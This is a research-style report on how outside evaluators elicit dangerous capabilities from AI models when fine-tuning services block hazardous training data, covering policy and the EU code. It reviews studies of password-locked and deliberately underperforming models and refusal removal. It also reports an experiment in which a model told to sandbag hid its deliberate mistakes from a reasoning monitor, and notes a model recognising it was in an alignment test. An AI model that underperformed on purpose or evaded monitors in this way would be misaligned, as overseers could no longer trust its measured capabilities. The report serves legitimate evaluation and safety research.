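Real files may contain some clues to a customer's purpose. An evaluator's examples might look more like an exam, with a consistent layout and answers that experts have checked, while a misuser might collect whatever is available. These differences would help a provider only until misusers learned of them, because a layout is easy to copy. A harmless-looking file is also weak evidence that the customer is harmless. Egler and colleagues point out that a malicious dataset can look completely innocuous, and can produce a model that behaves well until it encounters a trigger known only to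 the attacker.

Evaluators and misusers may upload the same file, so a better file classifier can't tell them apart, but vetting the customer can help. As an invented example, suppose misusers outnumber evaluators two to one among the people who would upload a certain file, and evaluators are 100 times as likely as misusers to have a verifiable contract with a government institute. For a customer with such a contract, the odds change from 2 to 1 in favour of misuse to 50 to 1 against it.

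Customers have offered this kind of information. One poster in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* asked OpenAI to exempt a dataset from the screen, as OpenAI's support service had recommended, and had no reply after almost three weeks. Another poster in the thread had written to OpenAI's researcher access and safety teams and heard nothing for a month. These complaints are unverified, like the others, but if they are accurate, the problem was at least partly procedural.

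A provider could reply that a model that gives expert help with a dangerous experiment is dangerous if someone steals the evaluator's password, whatever the evaluator intended. On this view, the screen should apply regardless of intent, and evaluators should work somewhere more secure than a commercial service. This is a good argument for keeping the screen as the default for unknown customers, but a weaker one for allowing no exceptions, because a provider can limit the harm from a stolen password by restricting who can reach the model and deleting it after the test.

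### Proxy tasks, multiple-choice answers and redacted data

An evaluator who can't use hazardous examples might try to get the same benefit from safer ones. How well this could work depends on why the model scores badly.

A proxy task is a harmless task that requires the same skills as the hazardous one. For virology, it could be troubleshooting experiments on organisms that don't infect people. Fine-tuning on a proxy task should work well if the model has the relevant knowledge but has trouble with the test's format or stops before finishing. It would help less if the model refuses, since the model may learn to answer the harmless questions and still refuse the hazardous ones. It can't supply specialised knowledge that the training examples don't contain.

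Training can carry over further than expected, though. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes a genome model, which is trained on genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers had tried to withhold an ability from it, but the model regained that ability when researchers fine-tuned it on related data. A chat model might behave differently, but the result raises a problem for proxy data in general. If a harmless file brings out a hazardous ability for an evaluator, it will do the same for anyone else who uploads it, so a provider has more reason to block a proxy that works well.

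Proxy data might not comply with the rules either. OpenAI's rejection message also covers files meant to produce outputs that violate its policies. If an evaluator chose her examples to get hazardous answers later, the file could fall under that rule even if no line in it is objectionable. She would do better to tell the provider what the data are for than to rely on their looking harmless.

Multiple-choice data keep the real subject but reduce each answer to a letter. The answers then contain no instructions, although a screen that reads the questions could still flag those. But each example teaches the model very little. A file of 300 written answers of 200 tokens each provides 60,000 tokens to train on, while 300 letters provide about 300. This may be enough to teach the format, and perhaps to stop the model from refusing multiple-choice questions, but it gives the model no practice in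 writing a plan or working through a failed experiment. A model that picks the right explanation from four options might not have come up with it alone, so a higher multiple-choice score would be poor evidence of practical ability.

Redaction keeps the written answers but removes the dangerous details, such as quantities or the name of an ingredient. This can make the measurement worse, because the model is trained to predict everything in the file, including the gaps. If every answer has "[removed]" where a temperature should be, the model learns to write "[removed]" there too and scores badly on the details that matter most. Deleting the whole sentence avoids the marker but teaches the model to skip the step. An evaluator who controlled the training code could exclude the gaps from the loss so that the model learned nothing from them, but customers of a commercial service don't have that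 control.

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these substitutes with real hazardous data on a chat model. An evaluator could make one on an open-weight model, where she can train on both. If $s_0$ is the score before training, $s_{\text{full}}$ the score after training on the real data and $s_{\text{proxy}}$ the score after training on the substitute, the share of the improvement that the substitute recovers is

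$$r = \frac{s_{\text{proxy}} - s_0}{s_{\text{full}} - s_0}$$

If the scores were 30%, 50% and 45%, for example, $r$ would be 0.75. The evaluator could then use the substitute on the closed model and treat the result as probably too low. She couldn't correct it by dividing the closed model's improvement by 0.75, because the two models may differ in how much they know and how firmly they refuse. But if $r$ were low, she would know that a disappointing score on the closed model might be due to the substitute data.

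## What fine-tuning adds to measured capability when nothing is blocked

Researchers who have a model's weights can train it on any data they like, so their experiments give a rough idea of how much capability an evaluator misses when a fine-tuning service blocks her training data. She may miss almost none of the model's potential score or nearly all of it, depending mainly on why the model did badly before training.

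### Models built to hide an ability

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true best score, so it is hard to tell whether an elicitation method has reached it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, addressed this by building models with a known hidden ability. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows how much performance an evaluator could recover without it.

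To lock a model, the team fine-tuned it on two sets of examples together:

$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x,\; y_{\text{weak}})\} \cup \{(\text{password} + x + \text{password},\; y_{\text{strong}})\}$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y_{\text{weak}}$ is the answer of a much weaker model and $y_{\text{strong}}$ is a good answer. The locked models had about 7 billion weights. Their tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a piece of code, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

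The researchers then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the team used answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their score with the password, however many examples were used in training. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a real evaluation, in which Anthropic tested Claude 3 for hazardous capabilities after training it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

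Training on one subject usually unlocked the model's abilities in the others too, even when each subject had its own password. But it had little effect when the training problems came from a subject on which the model had never hidden its ability. So a model fine-tuned on a harmless proxy task may keep underperforming on the hazardous subject if it already performed normally on the proxy.

Evaluators sometimes can't write a good answer but can recognise one, so the team also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, they had the model attempt 640 problems, trained it on the 64 best answers and repeated. This recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in code critiques. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's visible answers were so bad that few were worth reinforcing. A model that solves 1% of problems produces about 6 correct answers in a round of 640 attempts,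 while one that solves 0.1% has a roughly even chance of producing none.

A password lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually easy to undo. In a small-scale check, models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock, though the amounts were still small. The researchers also did not try to protect their models against clever prompts, and they consider the models a poor way to compare prompting with fine-tuning.

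### Prompting against fine-tuning

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, using models designed to resist detection. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into a red team and a blue team. The red team built five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the blue team had to work out which ones.

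The red team trained one of the two, Cedar, to match a weaker model's probabilities for each next token, so that its mistakes would look natural. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises. The red team also gave some of the models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to attract suspicion.

At first the blue team could not train the models. In 160 hours it read transcripts, examined internal activations and tried many prompts, including worked examples and sixteen system prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing Cedar and wrongly flagging all three harmless models. Prompting contributed heavily to these errors because it raised Cedar's scores less than those of two harmless models, and even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised a harmless model's score.

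The blue team then got permission to fine-tune. For each test, it trained a model for many epochs on one transcript of a stronger model solving one problem, and kept the saved copy with the highest score. On every test where Cedar had been underperforming, this training raised Cedar's score above what it got with the password. The same method worked on Oak, but the researchers learned this only later, because the blue team had run out of time to train on tasks that involve tools.

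| Model | Test | Points gained from one demonstration | Points gained from the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak (underperforming) | Capture-the-flag exercises | About 35 | 13 |
| Baobab (nothing hidden) | Graduate-level science questions | 10 | Not applicable |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (nothing hidden) | Reasoning problems | 10 | Not applicable |

Oak gained far more from training on the demonstration than from the password, so not all of the gain came from unlocking the model. Some of it may have come from repairing damage caused by the red team's own training. On the reasoning problems, where Oak's ability was not locked, it scored 8 points below the model it came from, with or without the password. Training on one demonstration recovered 7 of those points. Choosing the best saved copy by its test score also slightly inflates the result.

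Training also raised the scores of ordinary models that weren't hiding anything by 10 points. These gains made detection difficult, and the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly. But they give an evaluator who wants a model's best score a reason to train it.

Taylor and colleagues also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, without using examples from the tests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but the underperforming models did no better on the tests and mostly got worse. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and others, 2025), had recovered hidden performance through training, often with data much closer to the test. Testers can't rely on a helpful-only model, one trained not to refuse, to show its full ability, because it may still answer badly on purpose.

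Real underperformance might be harder to remove than a password lock, since a model that understood what it was doing could resist. It might also be easier to notice, because the model might have to reason about it in writing. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a model closer to this case, which underperforms because of what it believes about the test. Training on invented documents taught the model to expect a penalty for high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the share of questions on which it underperformed rose from 43% to 96%. This shows how easily training can create the problem, but not whether one good demonstration would remove it.

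### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

A model's developer can run the test that an outside evaluator would like to run. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did so at OpenAI before the company published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. They wanted to know how dangerous a skilled attacker with millions of dollars' worth of computing could make the model.

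They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to train one version that almost never refused, one for biology that also practised using a web browser, and one for cyber that practised on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. For the biology tests, they used a helpful-only version of o3.

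| Test | Result of the training | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | From 0, because the original refused, to above the expert baseline of 20% | Below o3 and level with the open-weight models |
| Multiple choice on practical know-how that is rarely written down | Final score one point above o3 | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Still below the expert baseline of 54% | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
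| Four outside biology tests, averaged | Similar to o3 | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Slight rise, within the margin of error | Below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks, without hints | 0% before and after | o3 also scored 0% |

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to the browser. An evaluator with a helpful-only model and a good search tool could probably get much of that improvement without any training. How much is unclear, because the team trained the model to browse better, and a search tool might have added less without that training.

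Neither change helped on the cyber tasks. The original model never refused them, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from misjudging how long commands would take, giving up too early or dropping promising approaches, which had little to do with security. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work with tools, so the researchers weren't surprised that more practice on security problems made little difference.

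They also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither added more than four percentage points. One demonstration had raised Oak's score by about 35 points on similar exercises, but Oak had a concealed ability, which gpt-oss apparently did not. Repeated attempts would have helped gpt-oss more, though slowly. The team estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

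OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the trained model did not reach the company's "High" threshold in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding suited OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, but the researchers list several ways they may have underestimated the risk. Their training sets were fairly small, and their tools were basic. They also didn't train the other open-weight models, whose worst-case scores would presumably have been higher too.

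### Refusals, knowledge and model size

The gpt-oss results came from one model of one size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, removed the refusals from Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and measured knowledge and willingness separately. They removed refusals either by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with full answers or by refusal ablation, which edits the weights directly to remove the internal direction associated with refusing.

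The test of knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each model's answer was read from the probabilities it gave to A, B, C and D, so even a model that was about to refuse produced an answer. Accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest to about 85% for the largest, and removing the models' refusals hardly changed it.

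Most of the original models refused nearly all of a separate set of openly dangerous biology questions, answering fewer than 5%, while some of the altered models answered up to 95%.

The researchers multiply the two figures to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability:

$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

If removing the refusals raises compliance from 5% to 95%, the score of a model with 55% accuracy goes from 0.03 to 0.52, and that of a larger model with 85% accuracy goes from 0.04 to 0.81. The original models look about equally safe, but the larger one's score rises much more. In actual measurements, the gap between the scores before and after removing refusals also grew with model size in both the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

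Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a crude measure. A model that guessed at random would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so it would score 0.24 if it complied 95% of the time. Accuracy is also measured on harmless questions, and a model may be worse at dangerous ones. A summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that the small training sets used may not bring out everything a model can do.

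Fine-tuning also typically lowered the models' scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the drop was smaller for larger models. Refusal ablation caused almost no drop, but it requires access to the model's weights. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model through a commercial service can check for a drop by testing the model on harmless questions before and after.

An evaluator whose fine-tuning data is blocked may still measure most of a model's multiple-choice knowledge, if the model answers the questions or the developer lets her see its probabilities. But she may miss nearly all of its ability to write answers to dangerous questions unless she has a helpful-only model.

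### Revealing an ability or teaching it

A gain from fine-tuning counts as elicited if the model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues informally define a model as having an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt isn't reasonable if it supplies the ability itself. For example, asking a model to translate French words like a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not.

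Training files differ in the same way. A few examples that show the model what a full answer looks like are like the request for a professional translation, and a file that contains the missing facts is like the dictionary. Most real files do some of both, so it helps to know how much training it takes to put missing knowledge into a model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that could be misused from the training data, to create models that actually lacked the knowledge. They then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models knew much less about the hazardous subjects than an unfiltered model and did as well on general tests.

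The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on scientific papers about those subjects. The filtered models stayed weak through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. By contrast, a few hundred steps or fewer have consistently been enough to undo safeguards that developers add after the original training. The evaluator's file of 300 written answers would contain about 60,000 tokens, one five-thousandth of the text used in that experiment. If a file that small produces a large gain across a whole subject, the model must have learned most of what it uses before the fine-tuning.

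This comparison is limited because the models were small, and larger ones may learn faster. Raw papers also teach a model to answer questions less efficiently than examples in the format of the test. The unfiltered model was weak too, since the researchers stopped when it reached about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a test on which always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They used stricter versions of the test to rule out such shortcuts.

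The filtered models could also use hazardous information in the prompt, and did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer. A search tool can therefore make up for some missing knowledge, which may be why browsing helped gpt-oss so much in biology. OpenAI had halved some of the biology data in that model's original training, but gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose data had not been reduced in the same way. Halving the data evidently has a much weaker effect than removing it.

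The genome model Evo 2 seems at first to contradict this, because it regained a withheld ability after fine-tuning on related data. Its developers had left the genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned it on viruses from one genus while holding back one species. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end chip, it predicted the held-back species' sequences as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training.

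But species in the same genus have very similar sequences, so the training data included close matches to the test sequences. When the team held back a whole genus, the model recovered much less. In one virus family, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts a sequence) fell by only about 20% after 1,000 steps, and in another it did not fall significantly after 2,000. The ability to predict a sequence also falls far short of the ability to design a dangerous virus, and Wei and colleagues say that their results don't show a real-world threat.

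Another of their tests makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning reveals existing knowledge or teaches something new. They scored how well the model ranked mutations by their effect on a virus, where 0 means no relation to the laboratory results and 1 means a perfect match. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. On a similar set of mutations, the researchers got 0.159 without any fine-tuning by training a linear probe, a simple formula that computes predictions from the model's internal activations. They conclude that the model had already encoded this knowledge despite the filtering.

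That conclusion may be too strong. The probe was trained on 5,600 measured mutations, so it could have learned some of the pattern from them rather than from Evo 2. The same method applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with no special training in genetics, gave a result that works out to about 0.10. Perhaps only the remaining 0.06 reflects what Evo 2 had learned from genomes.

An evaluator could use a similar comparison to separate the two effects. She would train a control model that lacks the knowledge on the same file, and subtract its gain:

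$$\text{revealed} \approx (s_1 - s_0) - (c_1 - c_0)$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the scores of the model she is testing before and after training, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are those of the control. If her model rises from 30% to 50% and the control from 28% to 34%, about 14 of the 20 points were probably in the model already. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models, which could serve as controls.

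The estimate would be rough. A stronger model may learn new facts from the file faster than the control does, which would make the revealed share look too large. If the file also taught the control the test's format, subtracting that gain would make the share look too small, because learning the format is part of elicitation. She could check the result by testing topics the file doesn't cover. A gain there is better evidence that the model already knew the facts, because training on one topic can't supply the facts of another.

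### How much fine-tuning adds beyond prompts, tools and a helpful-only model

The total gain from a blocked evaluator's starting point to a fully trained model has three parts:

$$s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{public}} = (s_{\text{helpful}} - s_{\text{public}}) + (s_{\text{tools}} - s_{\text{helpful}}) + (s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{tools}})$$

$s_{\text{public}}$ is the score of the model that customers use, and $s_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score of the helpful-only version. $s_{\text{tools}}$ is the helpful-only version's score with good prompts and tools, and $s_{\text{tuned}}$ is the score after training on tasks like the test. An evaluator who has everything except fine-tuning misses only the gain from $s_{\text{tools}}$ to $s_{\text{tuned}}$.

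In the gpt-oss study, fine-tuning seems to have added little beyond compliance and browsing, which accounted for most of the biology gains. The cyber training added almost nothing. Newer models can also often learn a test's format from instructions alone. This evidence supports the view that fine-tuning now adds little for an evaluator who has good access of other kinds.

But Wallace and colleagues were testing a model that OpenAI had just finished training with some of the best methods available, so fine-tuning may have had unusually little left to add. The harmless models in the auditing game gained 10 points on some tests from one demonstration. These models were small or altered, and the blue team picked the best saved copy, but the gain is large enough to matter if a developer's decision depends on a threshold.

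| Evaluator's situation | What she probably misses without fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Only the public model, which refuses her written questions | Nearly the whole score |
| Helpful-only model with good prompts and tools, nothing hidden | A few points, perhaps ten |
| Helpful-only model that underperforms on purpose | Possibly tens of points |

These judgements come from a handful of experiments, none of which compares all the options on one model. The underperforming models were also artificial, so the table doesn't show how often an evaluator would meet one. But an evaluator can't tell from scores alone whether a model is underperforming on purpose. The blue team still couldn't tell after 160 hours of prompting and analysis, and training was its most effective method.

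The evidence is therefore fairly convincing that fine-tuning would add little to most models' scores today. It does much less to justify dropping fine-tuning from tests, particularly since it comes from developers and researchers who were able to train their models and check.

### From open models to closed frontier ones

The finding most likely to apply to closed models is that refusals hide knowledge. It held for every size of Llama 3 that Dombrowski and colleagues tested, and for gpt-oss, whose developer keeps its main models closed. Since the gap grew with model size, refusals may hide the most knowledge in the most capable closed models.

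The small effect of cyber training is a less reliable guide. The study dates from August 2025, when gpt-oss and o3 both scored zero on the simulated networks without hints, so that test can't show whether training helps. Today's frontier models can do much more, and training might have a larger effect on a model that nearly succeeds at a long task than on one that fails at the first step. But it might have a smaller effect if developers have already trained their models on similar tasks.

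Closed models may also have gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI screened gpt-oss's original training data for hazardous biology with filters it had first used for GPT-4o, so at least one closed model was trained on similarly filtered data. If such a model improves after fine-tuning, an evaluator will find it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from new knowledge, because she can't inspect the original training data or train an unfiltered version for comparison.

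Single demonstrations may not work as well on models that reason at length. Taylor and colleagues warn that copying another model's answers could disrupt a reasoning model's own reasoning, and suggest reinforcement learning where evaluators can judge the results reliably. Their experiments used tests with clear correct answers, but for open-ended work such as planning research, there may be nobody who can write a good demonstration or grade the attempts with confidence.

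In the auditing game, the demonstrations came from a stronger model than those being tested. No stronger model exists to provide demonstrations for the best model in the world, and demonstrations from a weaker one may recover only part of its hidden capability, as happened when locked models were trained on Llama 7B's answers. Human experts would have to write the examples, which is slow and expensive, and the model may already be better than they are in some subjects.

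## What access outside evaluators get

OpenAI has given government testers versions of its models that refuse less than the public ones. Letting them train a model would be a further step. OpenAI's published accounts of four outside tests in 2026 don't mention fine-tuning.

### Four tests of OpenAI's models

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release. Apollo Research is an independent organisation that looks for deception and scheming in AI models. The system card, or safety report, that OpenAI released with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 describes tests by all three. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later UK AISI test of "monitorability", or how well an overseer could catch misbehaviour by reading the model's reasoning.

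| Test | Version of the model | Model's reasoning | Fine-tuning | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, cyber skills of GPT-5.5 | Stated: launch version, plus one with fewer cyber refusals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CAISI, cyber skills of GPT-5.5 | Stated: launch version, plus one with fewer cyber refusals | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Apollo Research, deception and sandbagging by GPT-5.5 | Stated: a version representative of the final model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
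| UK AISI, monitorability of GPT-6 Astra | Not mentioned | Implied: UK AISI comments on the raw reasoning | Not mentioned | Stated: "limited", with no number of days |

"Not mentioned" refers only to OpenAI's account of that test. An evaluator may have had more access than OpenAI described. None of the four accounts mentions OpenAI refusing a request to fine-tune.

CAISI's experts questioned the launch version of GPT-5.5 and switched to a less restricted version when it refused. The less restricted version refused less often in one subject, so it wasn't necessarily a helpful-only model. Testers also wouldn't know to switch if the launch version gave a weaker answer without openly refusing.

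UK AISI's results probably understate what GPT-5.5 can do even without further training. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. If its true success rate was 10%, a team that had the budget for only five attempts would have had a 59% chance of seeing them all fail. UK AISI also found that performance was still improving at the largest budgets it tried, 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks.

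Evaluators often have little time, too. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. UK AISI could not complete its planned tests of Astra as an agent carrying out long tasks with tools. Evaluators who fine-tune a model need time to see why it fails, adjust the training file and train again, even though a training run can take less than an hour and they can write their examples before the model arrives. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

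### When the developer runs or confirms the test

An outside organisation can also contribute a test without running it. OpenAI ran its own test of Astra using 322 virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra sometimes refused to answer in OpenAI's biology tests, so OpenAI reports a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| OpenAI's test of Astra | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold for concern |
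|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's virology questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Multiple choice on practical know-how | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |

The know-how test has 60 questions and a threshold of 48 correct answers. The model's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or evasive replies. If it had guessed at random on those 16, it would have had about 42 correct answers, below the threshold. If it knew those answers as well as the ones it gave, it would have had about 52, above the threshold. With a helpful-only model, evaluators could measure the score instead of estimating a range.

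Refusals did not change the verdict on laboratory protocols, because Astra scored 8.6 points below the threshold even when every refusal was counted as correct. Fine-tuning might have changed it, since some ordinary models gained 10 points from fine-tuning in Taylor and colleagues' study, though Astra may have less to gain. OpenAI had already decided to apply its "High" biology safeguards to Astra, so this result did not affect that decision, but a similar result could affect the decision for a model with lower scores on other tests.

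OpenAI acknowledges the gap. The card warns that further prompting or fine-tuning could bring out behaviour that neither OpenAI nor its outside partners observed.

METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out substantial tasks, has tested models for both companies. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 cites METR's testing as consistent with one of the company's conclusions. How strongly METR's testing supports that conclusion depends on the access METR had. If both sides tested the model only by prompting it, both could have missed an ability that only training would reveal.

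In 2025 OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Charnock and colleagues rank such a bare assurance as the lowest level of disclosure, because the evaluator doesn't see the results and can't look for mistakes in them.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead of training it

Evaluators who can't train a model may still be able to find out why it scored badly by reading its reasoning. The reasoning might show that the model deliberately withheld a correct answer, or that it failed to understand the question. Charnock and colleagues list this as a benefit of access to the full reasoning, which some evaluators now receive.

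Astra makes this method look less dependable. When OpenAI instructed the model to underperform on WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, an automated monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch covert underperformance reliably.

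UK AISI's tests help explain the change. Astra followed instructions about what its reasoning should contain in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI also estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure is under 4 minutes. UK AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

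In these experiments, Astra hid its underperformance because OpenAI told it to. When OpenAI told it to underperform and mentioned the monitor without asking it to evade detection, the monitor caught it about as often as before. So the experiments provide no evidence that Astra hides abilities of its own accord. But an evaluator can no longer take innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a model did its best.

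Apollo's results for GPT-5.5 are hard to interpret for a related reason. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50%, but it answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. In 52% of these samples, it showed clear signs of recognising that it was in an alignment test, and it sometimes mentioned sandbagging explicitly. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have avoided sandbagging because it recognised the test. Training it on good demonstrations would be another way to check for sandbagging.

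### Where fine-tuning sits in the access taxonomy

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, each combining model access, information about the model and time. They match each level to a standard in the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI.

| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Fine-tuning | Standard in the EU code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
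| 1 (black-box) | Query it, including helpful-only versions; read its reasoning; switch safety classifiers off | None | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 (grey-box) | Also see the probabilities of its output tokens and control how it picks them | On the evaluator's own data, without filtering | "State of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3 (white-box) | Also inspect and change its internal activations | Also with a loss function the evaluator chooses | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

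The paper's summary lists "custom fine-tuning" under white-box access, but its detailed tables list training on custom data under level 2. The difference matters because, under the code, companies are often expected to meet the "state of the art", while "more innovative" methods go beyond that standard. An evaluator with a file of virology questions needs only level 2. A custom loss function would help with special problems, such as excluding the gaps in redacted answers from training.

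There is little evidence that unfiltered fine-tuning is already state of the art. Charnock and colleagues cite supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets that OpenAI offered in 2023, which seems to have been its public service. That service screened training data from its launch, so it is not a precedent for unfiltered training. OpenAI is now closing it.

The paper's claim that level 2 is within companies' reach is better supported. Giving evaluators OpenAI's existing service without the training-data screen would require an agreement about security more than new technology. White-box access would be more experimental because, according to the paper, no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model.

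The paper also cites AEF-1, a proposed standard for outside evaluations. For this standard, the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access when a model's users have it. This is a sensible minimum, since evaluators should be able to do at least what customers can. But as companies stop offering fine-tuning to customers, evaluators would get less access under this recommendation.

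### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Companies that sign it can use it to comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers the most advanced models. The Code's drafters expected this part to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Appendix 3.2 of the code calls for companies to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to reduce the risk that a test misses an ability or that the model deceives its testers. Its examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, tools, and more computing power at test time. Companies must at least match the elicitation skills of the people they worry will misuse the model.

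Once the public can't train a company's models, the matching rule alone may not require fine-tuning. It would still require it if the company's risk scenarios include stolen weights or an insider who can train the model. The broader duty to use state-of-the-art methods applies in both cases, though the code accepts less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a serious risk.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers, including Anthropic and Alibaba Cloud, against these requirements. It counts giving a model more tokens or several attempts as elicitation, which is reasonable given how much UK AISI's scores depended on the token budget.

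Under Appendix 3.4 of the code, evaluation teams should receive adequate access to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients, output scores and reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Teams should also get enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that might make a score too low. Appendix 3.5 extends these provisions to independent outside evaluators.

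The list in Appendix 3.4 doesn't include fine-tuning. It does include gradients, which training code uses to calculate changes to a model's weights, but an evaluator who can see gradients can't necessarily apply those changes. A company could therefore argue that it has met the code by supplying a helpful-only model and its reasoning, and that "as appropriate" leaves any further access to the company's judgement.

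An evaluator could reasonably counter that access is inadequate if it makes state-of-the-art elicitation impossible, because the code requires outside tests to follow all of Appendix 3, including its elicitation standard. The code also says readers should interpret it according to its purpose of assessing and reducing serious risks. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may need to fine-tune a model to test its safeguards, because the code says safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks. The evaluator's reading seems better when prompting alone can't rule out a serious risk, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

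The code may also limit how a company screens an evaluator's work. Companies must not undermine an outside test by storing or analysing its inputs and outputs without the evaluator's permission. This rule could cover both the training-data screen and the tuned-model check. A training file may not count as a test input, but the rule suggests that a company should at least agree on any screening with the evaluator in advance.

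Companies that sign the code should continue to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to a model after its release. As part of this access, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text lists the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safety measures. It doesn't list fine-tuning either. Companies may exempt models that are similar to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

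### Four ways around the screen

If a commercial fine-tuning service would reject an evaluator's training data, the evaluator has four main alternatives. They differ in which causes of a low score they address (refusal, an unfamiliar task format or missing knowledge), how well they handle deliberate underperformance, and whom the public has to trust.

| Alternative | Refusal | Unfamiliar format | Missing knowledge | Deliberate underperformance | Whom the public must trust most |
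|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Yes | No | No | No | The developer |
| Exemption from screening for vetted evaluators | Yes | Yes | If the file supplies it | Often | The evaluator and whoever vets her |
| Training by the developer on the evaluator's data | Yes | Yes | If the file supplies it | Often | The developer |
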